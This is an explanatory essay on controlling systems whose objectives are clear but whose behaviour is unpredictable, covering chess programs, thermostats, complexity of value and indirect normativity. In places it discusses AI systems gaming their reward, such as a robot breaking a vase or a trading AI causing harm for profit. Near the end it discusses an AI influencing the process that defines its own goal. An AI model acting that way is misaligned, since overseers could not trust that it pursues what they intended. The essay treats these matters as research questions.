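# Controlling complex systems whose objectives are clear but whose behaviour people cannot predict

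## What do specifying, predicting and controlling a system mean?

Controlling a system means reliably bringing it into a chosen set of states or keeping it there. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a government tries to control an economy. Control is easiest when people can both state exactly what they want from the system and predict what it will do, but often they can only state what they want. Control theory, the science of complex systems and research on AI safety all deal with this situation, and a chess program is a simple example of it.

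FIDE's *Article 1*, the first article of the international chess federation's laws, defines each player's objective in one sentence, as attacking the opponent's king in such a way that the opponent has no legal move. Yet the people who built Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its next move. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives two reasons why they could not have programmed in a good move for every position. There are far too many positions, and a program that played only moves chosen by its programmers would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. So the programmers gave up predicting individual moves and relied instead on the expectation that the moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that count as won under the rules.

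"Could not tell" here means could not tell "without machine aid". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. The author of a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves unaided. With a second computer and a copy of the program, the author could run the copy on the same position and read off the move, provided the program makes no random choices. This is a prediction of a sort, but it takes as much computing as the move itself.

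### Objectives, paths and outcomes

An objective is either a rule that ranks a system's outcomes or actions, or a set of outcomes that the system should reach. Profit is an example of the first kind, since more is better, and checkmate is an example of the second, since it is a set of final positions. People specify an objective by writing it down precisely enough to determine which outcomes count as better. They can write down the objective itself or describe a procedure that would produce it.

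The laws of chess specify winning completely, so two strangers looking at the same board will agree on whether it is checkmate. Many goals are less fully specified. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the goal of keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C with an artist's goal of making a "good" piece of art. A mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which theorem it will be. People pursue goals like these all the time, and some do so reliably, but it is harder to tell whether they are getting closer.

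A clear objective can still be the wrong one. The range from 18 to 22 degrees is a proxy for comfort, but an office at 20 degrees can be damp, dark and miserable. Chess is a clear example but an unusually easy one, because the written objective matches what the players want.

It also matters whether the system itself represents the objective. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that nothing inside a toaster represents toast. The purpose is in the designer's mind, and a toaster with a cloth in it may start a fire. Deep Blue did compute the link between a move and its possible consequences, so winning was part of its calculations. Chin and colleagues separate the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that the entity uses to reach it. A thermostat is distinct from the person who chooses the temperature it maintains, but in a company, the people who set the goals are also part of the system for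 reaching them.

The path of a system is the sequence of states or actions it goes through, and the outcome is where it ends up. In chess, the path is the list of moves and the outcome is the result of the game. A claim about prediction needs to specify which of the two it concerns. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when its final goals are known. This claim concerns paths, so it is compatible with the observation in *Vingean uncertainty* that the consequences of Deep Blue's moves were easier to predict than the moves themselves. How far outcomes can be predicted beyond chess is a separate question.

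### Three senses of "complex"

People tend to call a system complex when they cannot predict it. *Complexity* (2010), an overview of the field, states at the start that complexity has no single definition. Its examples include a cell, a brain, a city, a market and the atmosphere. At least three senses of the word matter for control, and a system can be complex in one sense and simple in another.

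In one sense, a system is complex if it takes a long description to specify. The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) defines an object's Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest computer program, in some agreed language, that generates the object or a complete description of it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The measure can be applied to goals as well as systems. However, its exact value is usually very hard, and in some cases provably impossible, to calculate. It is also highest for pure noise, which is not what people usually mean when they call a city complex. Another overview, *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, treats the measure as historically important but a poor tool for analysing real complex systems.

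In another sense, roughly defined in that overview, a complex system has many parts that vary a great deal and depend strongly on one another. A heap of sand has an enormous number of grains, but it isn't complex in this sense because the grains are much alike and their order hardly matters. In a market, each trader responds to prices that the other traders move, so studying the traders one at a time would miss most of what drives the price.

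The remaining sense concerns how much work prediction takes. If you start with 1 and keep doubling, the last digit runs 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeats, so you can work out that it will be 6 after a thousand doublings without doing them all. Some systems seem to offer no such shortcut. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what such a system will do is to compute almost as many steps as it does.

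Wolfram's examples are three cellular automata, each a row of cells in three colours. At each step, a fixed rule recolours every cell according to the colours around it. Two of the automata fall into simple repetition, so anyone can deduce a late row without drawing the rows in between. The third shows no such pattern, and Wolfram writes only that its behaviour "appears" to be irreducible.

Computational irreducibility is hard to define precisely. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes it informally as meaning that "there is no formula that directly gives step n". This definition fails if someone can reach step *n* by a different series of steps that closely resembles the system's own, even though that is no real shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) fixes this with a formal definition that covers any computable function *f* on the natural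 numbers. Roughly, *f* is irreducible if nobody can compute *f*(*n*) without following essentially the same route through *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n* − 1). The paper proves that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its *n*th state can be faster than the simulation. Someone would have to show separately whether a given market, brain or program meets this condition.

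"Complex" may refer to different properties in "complex systems need complex goals" and "complex systems are unpredictable". A cellular automaton with a one-line rule has a short description but may still be irreducible, meaning that the only way to find a later state is to compute every step before it. A printed table of random digits has a long description, but its entries do not interact, so a reader can look up the thousandth without reading the others.

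Unpredictability does not always come from irreducibility. Deep Blue's developers could not foresee its moves because they played chess less well than it did, and a stronger program might guess many of those moves with less work than Deep Blue needed. Chaos is another source of unpredictability. Wolfram explains that, according to chaos theory, complete prediction requires a system's full starting state as well as its rules, and people seldom know the full starting state. Irreducibility can prevent prediction even when people know both. So when a system is called unpredictable, it makes sense to ask who is trying to predict it and with what tools.

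### What counts as control

Chin and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the large literature on losing control of AI rarely explains what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

Several conditions keep the definition of control from being trivial. The goal must be physically possible, so nobody is in control of a plan to travel faster than light. The method must work reliably, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating was not in control of winning. The outcome must also depend on what people do, so humanity does not control the sunrise. The reliability required depends on the case. An engineer might require a machine to stay within its operating conditions 95% of the time, while a traveller might accept a plan that gets them to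 their destination barring extraordinary circumstances.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define control more narrowly in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do. They say that system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to achieve the states that A desires. This definition requires a controller and something under its control, whereas Chin and colleagues ask only whether someone can get what they set out to get. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people could lose control of their food supply because AI systems had disrupted it, even if no AI system had gained control of anything. Both definitions describe the target as a set of states, and neither requires anyone to be able to list the steps by which the system will get there. A definition cannot settle whether people can have control in practice without such a list.

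It is possible to control a result without controlling every action that leads to it. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company sets routes and offers a bonus for meeting a delivery target, while the drivers steer the trucks.

Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish four kinds of control by how much the controller leaves to the controlled system. The four kinds come from Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which illustrates them with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop.

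- **Explicit control.** The car obeys the literal order and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control.** Common sense acts as a safety layer over the order. The car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- **Aligned control.** The software also infers the intention behind the order. The passenger probably wants a toilet, so the car drives to the nearest rest stop.
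- **Delegated control.** The passenger gives no order. The software decides what would be best for her in the long term and stops at the gym.

With each case from the highway to the gym, the passenger has to specify less, the software needs to understand her better, and she becomes less able to predict where the car will stop. Yampolskiy considers the AI to be in control in the last case. He concludes from the whole range that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people in charge can give contradictory or malevolent orders, and machines in charge leave people without control.

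Under the definition from Chin and colleagues, the passenger was also not in control in the gym case, because she never set that goal, even if she becomes fitter. The rest stop is harder to classify. If the inference was right, she got what she wanted without stating it, and Chin and colleagues allow for unstated goals. If it was wrong, she lost control of a car whose software was built to serve her. This difficulty doesn't arise with a chess program, because the laws of chess define winning unambiguously.

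### Fixing actions in advance and using feedback

A controller can either fix all its actions beforehand or measure the system repeatedly and correct it as it goes. Chin and colleagues describe the second approach, feedback control, as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing also picks up the effect of the last intervention.

A little arithmetic shows the difference. Imagine an office that loses heat every hour at a tenth of the gap between the indoor and the outdoor temperature. If the heater adds *h* degrees an hour, the office settles where gain and loss balance:

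*T*(indoor) = *T*(outdoor) + 10*h*

Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is 5°C and the caretaker wants the office at 20°C. He sets the heater to 1.5 degrees an hour and goes home. If the forecast is right, the office settles at 20°C. If it is −5°C outside instead, the office settles at 10°C, and nothing in the plan corrects the error.

Now suppose the office has a thermostat and a heater that can add 3 degrees an hour. The thermostat reads the temperature every few minutes and switches the heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C. On the −5°C day the heater runs more, about five-sixths of the time, and the office stays close to 20°C. Nobody had to forecast the weather or know when a colleague would open a window, and the exact times when the heater switches on and off remain unpredictable.

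Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish between robustness and stability. A state is robust if it stays within the desired set despite disturbances, and stable if it tends to return there after a disturbance pushes it out. An office that drops to 17 degrees when someone opens a window and then climbs back to 20 has shown stability but, on that occasion, not robustness.

Feedback also has limits. In a blizzard at −15°C, the same heater warms the office to only 15°C even when it runs constantly. Chin and colleagues discuss this limit in terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from cybernetics that a controller needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it will meet. Speed matters too, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the heater.

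Researchers also disagree about how much a controller must understand. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby to support the view that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it acts on. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem as applying only to *optimal* regulators, and note that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The thermostat example supports the narrower reading, because the thermostat's only "model" of the office is the built-in assumption that heating makes the room warmer.

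Chess also requires feedback. A list of White's moves written before the game would be useless after the first unexpected reply, so a chess program computes each move from the new position after its opponent has replied.

### Four cases

The table gives an everyday example of each combination of clear or unclear objectives and predictable or unpredictable behaviour. Behaviour counts as predictable here if an ordinary observer could foresee the path the system takes without running a copy of it.

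| | Predictable behaviour | Unpredictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear objective** | A kitchen timer rings after ten minutes. | A friend drives a visitor to the airport through streets the visitor does not know. |
| **Unclear objective** | A weekly staff meeting follows the same agenda every time, and nobody remembers what it is for. | An artist sets out to make a "good" painting. |

The drive to the airport comes from the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but knows where the car is heading. The chess program belongs in the same cell. The boundaries between cells are not sharp. The thermostat falls on both sides of one, because people can predict what it will do at 17 degrees but not when the room will next be at that temperature.

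A system with an unclear objective is hard to control even if its behaviour is predictable. If an artist cannot say which paintings would count as good, it is hard for anyone else to check whether she has succeeded. When the objective is clear and the behaviour is predictable, an engineer can work out what the system will do, compare that with the objective and change the design before switching the system on.

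When a system's objective is clear but its behaviour is unpredictable, people can still judge whether it has succeeded, but they cannot check its actions in advance. The visitor knows the destination but cannot tell whether a particular left turn reflects local knowledge or a mistake. This is the case to study because a failure of control here could not be due to a vague goal. It would have to come from the unpredictability or from something that accompanies it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for confidence in the result, while Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Both sides accept that people may be unable to foresee the specific actions of such systems, but they disagree about how much else is lost as a result.

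## Does a more complex system need a more complex objective?

A system with many parts and abilities might seem to need a complex objective. To compare the complexity of the two, we need a measure that applies to both, such as description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses *K*(*x*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object *x*. Switching to another programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. The choice of language could therefore account for a gap of a few bits between two objects, but usually not for a gap of many millions.

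A program represents the objective by picking the better of two outcomes or checking whether an outcome belongs to the target set. A complete record of the system's parts and settings represents the system.

### A short objective and a large player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the rules by turning them into a syntax tree, a branching diagram of their logical structure. Go had 501 nodes and 125 separate rules, and chess had 1,551 nodes and 238 rules. These counts depend on the notation, and Yang and colleagues warn that the counts don't estimate exact description length or how hard a game is to play well. The counts do show that the rules are short. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, according to *A Survey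 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A few lines of code can score every position in which a game can end.

A program that plays Go well takes up far more room than the code that scores the game. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, relies on a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A training program, not a person, set the numbers inside the network by adjusting them over many games that the system played against itself. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the scoring code takes 1 kilobyte, the training program 50 kilobytes and the finished network 100 megabytes. The player is then 100,000 times the size of its objective.

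There is a catch in this comparison. The training program produced the network, so "run the training program" is itself a description of the network, and a short one. The general rule is that for any computable procedure *f*,

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant. With the invented numbers, the network's description length is at most about 51 kilobytes plus a constant, provided that the random choices in training come from a generator with a short starting value. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect of the measure. AlphaZero, a later system of the same kind, learned to play at a superhuman level from simple rules and a simple algorithm, and it seems wrong to conclude that it learned almost nothing. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the length of the best model of some data among models that run within a fixed time. A recipe that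 takes weeks to unpack then no longer counts as a short description.

Anyone storing or inspecting the network has to deal with 100 megabytes, however short the recipe was. But by either measure, the objective does not become more complex as the player does. If DeepMind had trained a network ten times as large, the scoring code would have stayed the same.

Longer rules may still make a game harder to master. Yang and colleagues gave seven combinations of AI model and coding software the rules of 12 competition games and had them write and revise programs to play against 1,920 programs written for earlier human contests. At least one combination reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. The games with longer rules also had more opponents, at least 170 each compared with at most 141 for the others, so stronger competition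 could explain part of the difference.

A game can have long rules and a short objective. *Dorado*, one of the harder games, has 616 rules about mines, gold and four classes of hero, most of which describe the world in which the player acts. A player wins by destroying the other player's base, and a short formula decides games that run out of time.

"Goal complexity" can also refer to what an agent has to do to reach a goal, rather than to the goal's length. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use it this way in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which grades goal complexity from 0 to 5. They give AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, a 2 because it pursues a single goal through a complicated sequence of actions. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort. On this scale, choosing the right interest rate for a country is a more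 complex goal than turning off a light, although both fit in one sentence. The scale is useful for judging how hard an agent will be to check, but it cannot show whether complex systems need long objectives, because it partly measures the system's abilities.

### Simple purposes and complex behaviour

Wolfram explains why people expect a system with a simple purpose to behave simply. If a system achieves a purpose that can be stated in one line, that line summarises at least part of what the system does. Traditional engineering strengthens this expectation, because engineers tend to build from parts whose behaviour they can predict with a simple formula, and many machines repeat the same motion.

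The summary need not cover the rest of the behaviour, however. "It wins at Go" is a short, true summary of a Go program, but it leaves out every move. Wolfram describes systems in which only fairly complex behaviour can satisfy a simple constraint. He also believes that more advanced technology will almost inevitably use more complex behaviour even for simple purposes. His examples prove that complex behaviour can serve a simple purpose, but his claim about technology is a forecast, and many simple purposes, such as timing food as it cooks, still have simple solutions.

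Some alignment researchers use this relation to recognise goals. They suggest that a system has a goal when a short description of what it is trying to achieve can replace a long description of what it does. For example, the behaviour of a robot that can move in four directions through a maze can be written as a table with one move for each square. At two bits per square, the table takes 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 2 million bits for a maze of a million squares, and most such tables have no shorter description. But if the robot learns from a reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else, the description "train it to reach the exit" stays the same length however large the maze is.

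A program that searches for winning moves in noughts and crosses will still win if someone changes the winning condition, but a table of moves worked out for the old condition will not.

A short description is not enough to show that a system has a goal. A machine that always turns left has a short description, but it does nothing to make sure it can keep turning left when something blocks its way. Supporters of the proposal accept this example and look for a further condition, perhaps that the goal must concern the world outside the machine.

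Because of the same compression, one error in the reward can change the robot's behaviour in every square, while one wrong entry in a table of moves spoils it in only one. Someone who reads the reward may not foresee the effect.

### The limit that memory sets

A large system can have a short objective. It is harder for a small system to have a long one, because a system that represents its objective must store it. Suppose that a system stores its objective in *b* bits of memory and that everything else about it is fixed. The memory has 2^*b* possible settings, and each can stand for at most one objective, so the system's objective can be one of at most 2^*b*. With 10 bits the limit is 1,024, which is enough for a digital thermostat to have a separate target temperature for every tenth of a degree from 0 to 102.3°C.

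This bound limits the number of possible objectives but not the length of each one. A 10-bit switch could select one of 1,024 objectives that each fill a book, but the books would take up memory elsewhere in the system. The inequality for description length covers that case. If a fixed procedure can read the objective from a complete record of the system, the objective's description length exceeds the system's by at most the length of the procedure plus a constant. A long objective therefore needs a system large enough to hold it, though a large system can still have a short objective. The inequality does not apply to a purpose that exists only in a designer's mind, such as a toaster's.

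This limit appears as an exception in the debate over the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) proposed the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* but allowed for some "weak constraints". One is that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. The system also needs enough processing power to use its goal in making decisions. Bostrom adds that an agent might have reason to discard part of its goal if storing that part takes a lot of resources and the agent is unlikely ever to need it.

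In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are "of feasible complexity" and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He rules out goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time.

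The planets illustrate a limit on an objective's length, and the twenty years illustrate a limit on time. An objective can be within the first limit but exceed the second. "Reach a Go position from which Black wins with perfect play" is short, but checking whether an early position meets it could take more computing than anyone will ever have. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* covers both limits in a strong form of the thesis, which states that an intelligent agent with a given goal faces no extra difficulty beyond the "computational tractability of that goal".

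Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replies to Bostrom that at least two of these constraints look strong. Counting positions in Go helps show how far he is right. Go has roughly 10^170, or 2^565, legal positions, so a system needs about 565 bits, or 71 bytes, to specify one of them as its target. But an objective can be any set of positions, and since each position is either in or out, there are 2^(10^170) sets. A system that could hold any one of them would need 10^170 bits of memory. The observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, so any possible machine could hold only a tiny fraction of these objectives.

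Nearly all of those objectives, however, are lists of positions with no pattern, and nobody would have a reason to want them. The constraint matters much less for goals that people have. Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal that at least one human has had, for instance by copying a brain digitally. If he is right, human goals fit into a memory the size of a brain, but the difficulty may lie in writing them down rather than in fitting them into a machine.

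### Objectives that may have to be long

The complexity-of-value thesis holds that what people want from a powerful AI has no short description. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky applies the thesis to an AI that has to do the right thing without further information from people. He argues that its objective would have to contain a large amount of data, and that any simple goal proposed as sufficient is almost certainly wrong.

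Yudkowsky's first reason is that people value many things that do not seem to reduce to one another. He cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against dropping freedom from the list on the grounds that people want it because it makes them happy. A system with little power that cared only about happiness might give people some freedom to make them slightly happier, but a very powerful one would have better ways to produce happiness, such as making large numbers of brains and setting them to maximum happiness.

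The thesis would follow from three claims:

1. Human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
2. No short principle captures those facts, and no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes either.
3. Small omissions can destroy most of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, if the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody conscious to live that life.

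Yudkowsky supports the second claim with a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed, and he says fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened to 990 bytes. That bound is correct but very loose. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the counting bound that Finzi and colleagues set out puts the share below 1 in 2^80, or about 1 in 10^24.

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about human values, because it applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. A long table of planetary positions also looks irregular until somebody finds the law of gravity. The counting argument gives a reason to doubt any particular short formula offered without evidence. Theories that reduce all value to one thing, as Bentham's does to pleasure, provide better evidence for the thesis, because people keep finding examples that these theories handle badly.

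Yudkowsky also says the thesis would be false if someone found a reliable way, using practical and acceptable development methods, to write an AI's objective as a short structure that led the AI to achieve enough of the possible value. A machine that maximised the number of diamonds would not count against the thesis, since nobody thinks diamonds are all that matters.

Some short programs that identify human values would not count against the thesis either. Yudkowsky imagines a machine with about 100 internal states that identifies human values by rerunning evolutionary histories until one produces beings like us. This would be a short description of something long, just as a training program is a short description of a Go network. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard enormous numbers of thinking beings. The thesis is therefore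 narrower than the claim that human values have a high *K*. It is about objectives that developers could write out directly, and leaves open whether they could instead specify a procedure that would produce the objective.

The test is hard to apply because people disagree about how much value is "enough". Yudkowsky himself accepts that nobody can prove the thesis definitively without first settling what makes something valuable. The thesis is hard to refute for the same reason.

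If the thesis is right, more powerful systems need longer objectives. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases. A complex environment contains so many such things that programmers are unlikely to list a penalty for each. A Go program can only place stones, so its objective can safely leave out vases, as can a thermostat's. A system that can affect almost everything people care about will still work with a one-line objective, but it may sacrifice whatever that line leaves out.

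### Does unpredictability prevent specification?

A further argument in the alignment literature makes the difficulty depend on chaos. It aims to show that nobody can in practice design an advanced AI that never games its goals, meaning that it never satisfies the letter of an objective while missing the point. It concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to increase a numerical reward, and it runs as follows:

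1. People can forecast a complex system only up to some horizon, because they never know its starting state exactly and small errors grow.
2. When a forecast fails, they often cannot tell whether they left out an important variable or measured the known variables too coarsely. So they cannot be sure which variables matter.
3. A reinforcement learner responds only to what its reward includes.
4. A complete reward would have to include every variable that matters. Since people cannot draw up that list, the system will eventually find a way to score well that they did not want.

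A thermostat is a counterexample to the general conclusion. An office manager can say that the room should stay between 18 and 22 degrees without knowing what its temperature will be, and a perfect weather forecast would not make that instruction clearer.

The argument's proponent answers that it was meant for advanced, general-purpose systems, and gives the example of an AI that trades on financial markets. Because markets are chaotic, an AI given the seemingly good objective of maximising profit may develop strategies with harmful effects that nobody foresaw. Even the best information available at the time may not be enough to prevent this. On this view, specification works only for goals within the forecast horizon, so people would have to break long-term goals into short enough pieces. It is unclear whether they could always do so.

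The trading example mixes the problem of choosing an objective with the problem of pursuing it. "The balance of this account on 31 December" is a precise objective, because anyone can read the balance on that day and a higher balance is better. The chaos of the market makes this objective hard to pursue, because it is hard to decide in March what to buy. If the trading harms other people, the objective was wrong because it left them out, and its author could have made the same mistake in a perfectly predictable market.

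One critic of the argument makes this point by imagining that people could forecast every physical system perfectly, apart from the AI itself. They would still have no reliable way to write down everything they want and get an AI to adopt it. The proponent partly agrees, but replies that solving chaos is necessary for preventing gaming, even if it is not sufficient. The thermostat shows that it is not necessary in every case.

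The second step is also too strong. Forecasters can sometimes tell the two causes of error apart by measuring more precisely. The forecast should improve if coarse measurement caused the error, but an error from a missing variable will tend to remain.

Still, unpredictability can get into an objective in at least two ways. The first is through substitutes for what people actually want. Someone who wants a company to be healthy in twenty years cannot wait that long to reward a learning system, so she rewards something she can measure now, such as this quarter's sales. She is forecasting that good sales now lead to a healthy company later, and if she is wrong, the mistake becomes part of the written objective. The second is through lists of things to protect. A list covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, and they will miss more in an unpredictable world. The scoring rule of Go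 avoids this problem because it is general, so it applies even to positions that nobody has ever seen. The problem is more serious if the complexity-of-value thesis is true, because then no short general rule is available.

One response is to write rules for action instead of objectives about final outcomes. An outcome objective for the trading system would be "have as much money as possible by December". A rule for action would be "never put more than 5% of the money into one company, and sell any share that has fallen by 10%". The system can follow this rule using only what it knows today, and an inspector can check each trade on the day it happens. The proponent of the chaos argument accepts that the problem becomes easier if how good an action is depends only on the action itself.

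Choosing a good rule may still require a forecast. If many traders sell whenever a share has fallen by 10%, one fall can set off sales that cause a deeper one, and nobody can see this by checking the trades one at a time. Rules for action can also become very long. A short objective such as "reach the exit" replaces a table of moves that grows with the maze, and people who use rules instead have to write some of that table themselves. They could avoid this with a rule such as "do what we would want if we knew what you know". They can write that rule without a long-range forecast, but it is short only because the system has to work out what they would want.

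## Can more computing power make very complex goals specifiable?

One argument for optimism is that a goal is hard to specify when it has more cases than anyone could list, and computers are good at handling large numbers of cases. A person's brain is a finite physical object, yet it can tell many better outcomes from worse ones, especially with time to think. A powerful enough computer could run the same process, learn to imitate it from examples, or apply a definition too long for any human to work through. So a computer could represent any goal a person can have, and as computers improve, complexity should stop being an obstacle to telling machines what people want.

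The argument could be about any of four tasks. Defining a goal means settling which outcomes count as better, even if nobody can work out the answer in a particular case. Evaluating it means working out that answer. Approximating it means getting answers that are close enough, or right often enough, to be useful. Pursuing it requires actions that tend to bring about the better outcomes. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on teaching human values to AI, is only about defining the goal. It allows "hopelessly impractical schemes", including infinite computing power and unlimited questions to a human, as long as the result would in theory determine what the AI should do.

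### Thirty features and a chess position

Suppose that thirty yes-or-no features describe an outcome completely, such as whether anyone got hurt and whether the work finished on time. There are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A goal that labels each combination acceptable or unacceptable is a table with that many entries. At one bit per entry, the table needs 134 megabytes, which fits on a phone. With 300 features, it would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

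Many such goals have far shorter descriptions. "Acceptable if nobody got hurt and at least 20 of the other 29 features are present" can be written in one line of code. A goal that gives a weight to each feature and each pair of features needs 465 numbers for 30 features and 45,150 for 300.

Filling in the table is harder than storing it, because somebody has to decide what each entry should be. A person who judged one combination per second without sleeping would take 34 years. A faster computer would not shorten this, because the judgements have to come from her. If her goal has a short description, the computer could predict most of her answers from a sample, and a few thousand judgements might be enough to estimate 465 weights. If the table has no pattern, the computer cannot predict the remaining entries from the ones she has filled in.

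In chess, the definition is complete but the calculation is too long. The laws of chess make every finished game a win for White (+1), a draw (0) or a loss for White (−1). The value *V* of any other position *p* under perfect play follows from the positions *p*′ that one legal move can reach:

*V*(*p*) = the largest *V*(*p*′) if it is White's turn, and the smallest *V*(*p*′) if it is Black's.

This rule and the laws it depends on fit on about a page. The laws also end any game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move, so every position has exactly one value.

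Nobody knows whether perfect play from the starting position in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. There are roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined 10^18 of them per second would need over a billion times the age of the universe to examine them all. A clever search could skip many positions, but no known method skips nearly enough.

More computing power has let programmers calculate and store exact values for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. In other positions, chess programs use approximations that are good enough to beat every human player. Computing power has therefore greatly helped programmers evaluate, approximate and pursue this goal, but it did not help them define it.

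People can sometimes approximate one aspect of a quantity but not another. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about giving values to AI, uses the example of the number of primes below *N* = 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but complicated to compute. The standard estimate, *N*/ln *N*, is accurate to about one part in 10^30, but no practical method could determine whether the number is odd or even. An AI could therefore act today on a goal that depended on the number's size, but it could only guess if the goal depended on whether the number was odd.

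Computing power also cannot replace missing information about what people want. A computer with a complete record of everything a person has ever done would still have to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. If she loses at chess, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and both explanations fit every move. A computer with unlimited power could list all such explanations. To choose between them, it would need an assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes, which observation alone cannot supply.

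### Specifying a process instead of a result

Someone who cannot write down a goal may still be able to describe a procedure that would produce it. This is indirect specification, which the AI literature usually calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition mathematically precise. The construction has four steps:

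1. Record a human brain's behaviour in detail, and let *H* be the simplest model consistent with the record. Finding *H* would take an enormous search, but the definition only has to settle which model the search would find.
2. Let *T* be a computer with no limits on speed or memory. This step requires no hardware, because a formal definition of a programming language with unlimited memory is enough.
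3. Imagine that the person whom *H* describes can use *T* for as long as she likes. She can program pleasant surroundings for herself, create colleagues by copying herself or simulating worlds like Earth, and think with them about what should happen in the real world.
4. At the end, the process outputs a number, *U*. The AI's objective is to make *U* as high as possible.

An AI could affect the result of a calculation that nobody runs, because the hypothetical people have enough computing power to work out what the AI does in the real world and can make the number depend on it. If they would choose a high number for an AI that helps people and a low number for one that harms them, an AI that maximises *U* has a reason to help.

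Nobody ever builds *T*, and unlimited computing appears only in the definition. It keeps the definition short because Christiano does not have to anticipate what the hypothetical people would conclude. The AI does not have to run the calculation either. A participant in Christiano's *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), an online discussion of the proposal, pointed out that the AI could start on weak hardware and reason about the likely result. Faster computers in the real world would not make *U* any better defined, though they might help an AI estimate it.

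Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Objections to the construction

One participant in the 2012 discussion worried that the AI could influence the process that defines its goal. If the hypothetical people think about the AI while deciding, their decision depends on what the AI does. The AI might then act to make them choose a standard that is easy to meet. Another participant replied that the hypothetical people should take no input from the AI and should not simulate it, at least at first. The AI could then affect how well the world scored, but not the standard for scoring it.

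Christiano preferred to leave this decision to the hypothetical people. They could simulate the AI once they understood how to do so safely, which would let them control its behaviour in detail. His answer relies heavily on their being careful enough.

A similar problem can arise in an agent that learns its values as it develops, because the agent may have a reason to steer the learning towards values that suit it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Leaving a goal open at the start therefore doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

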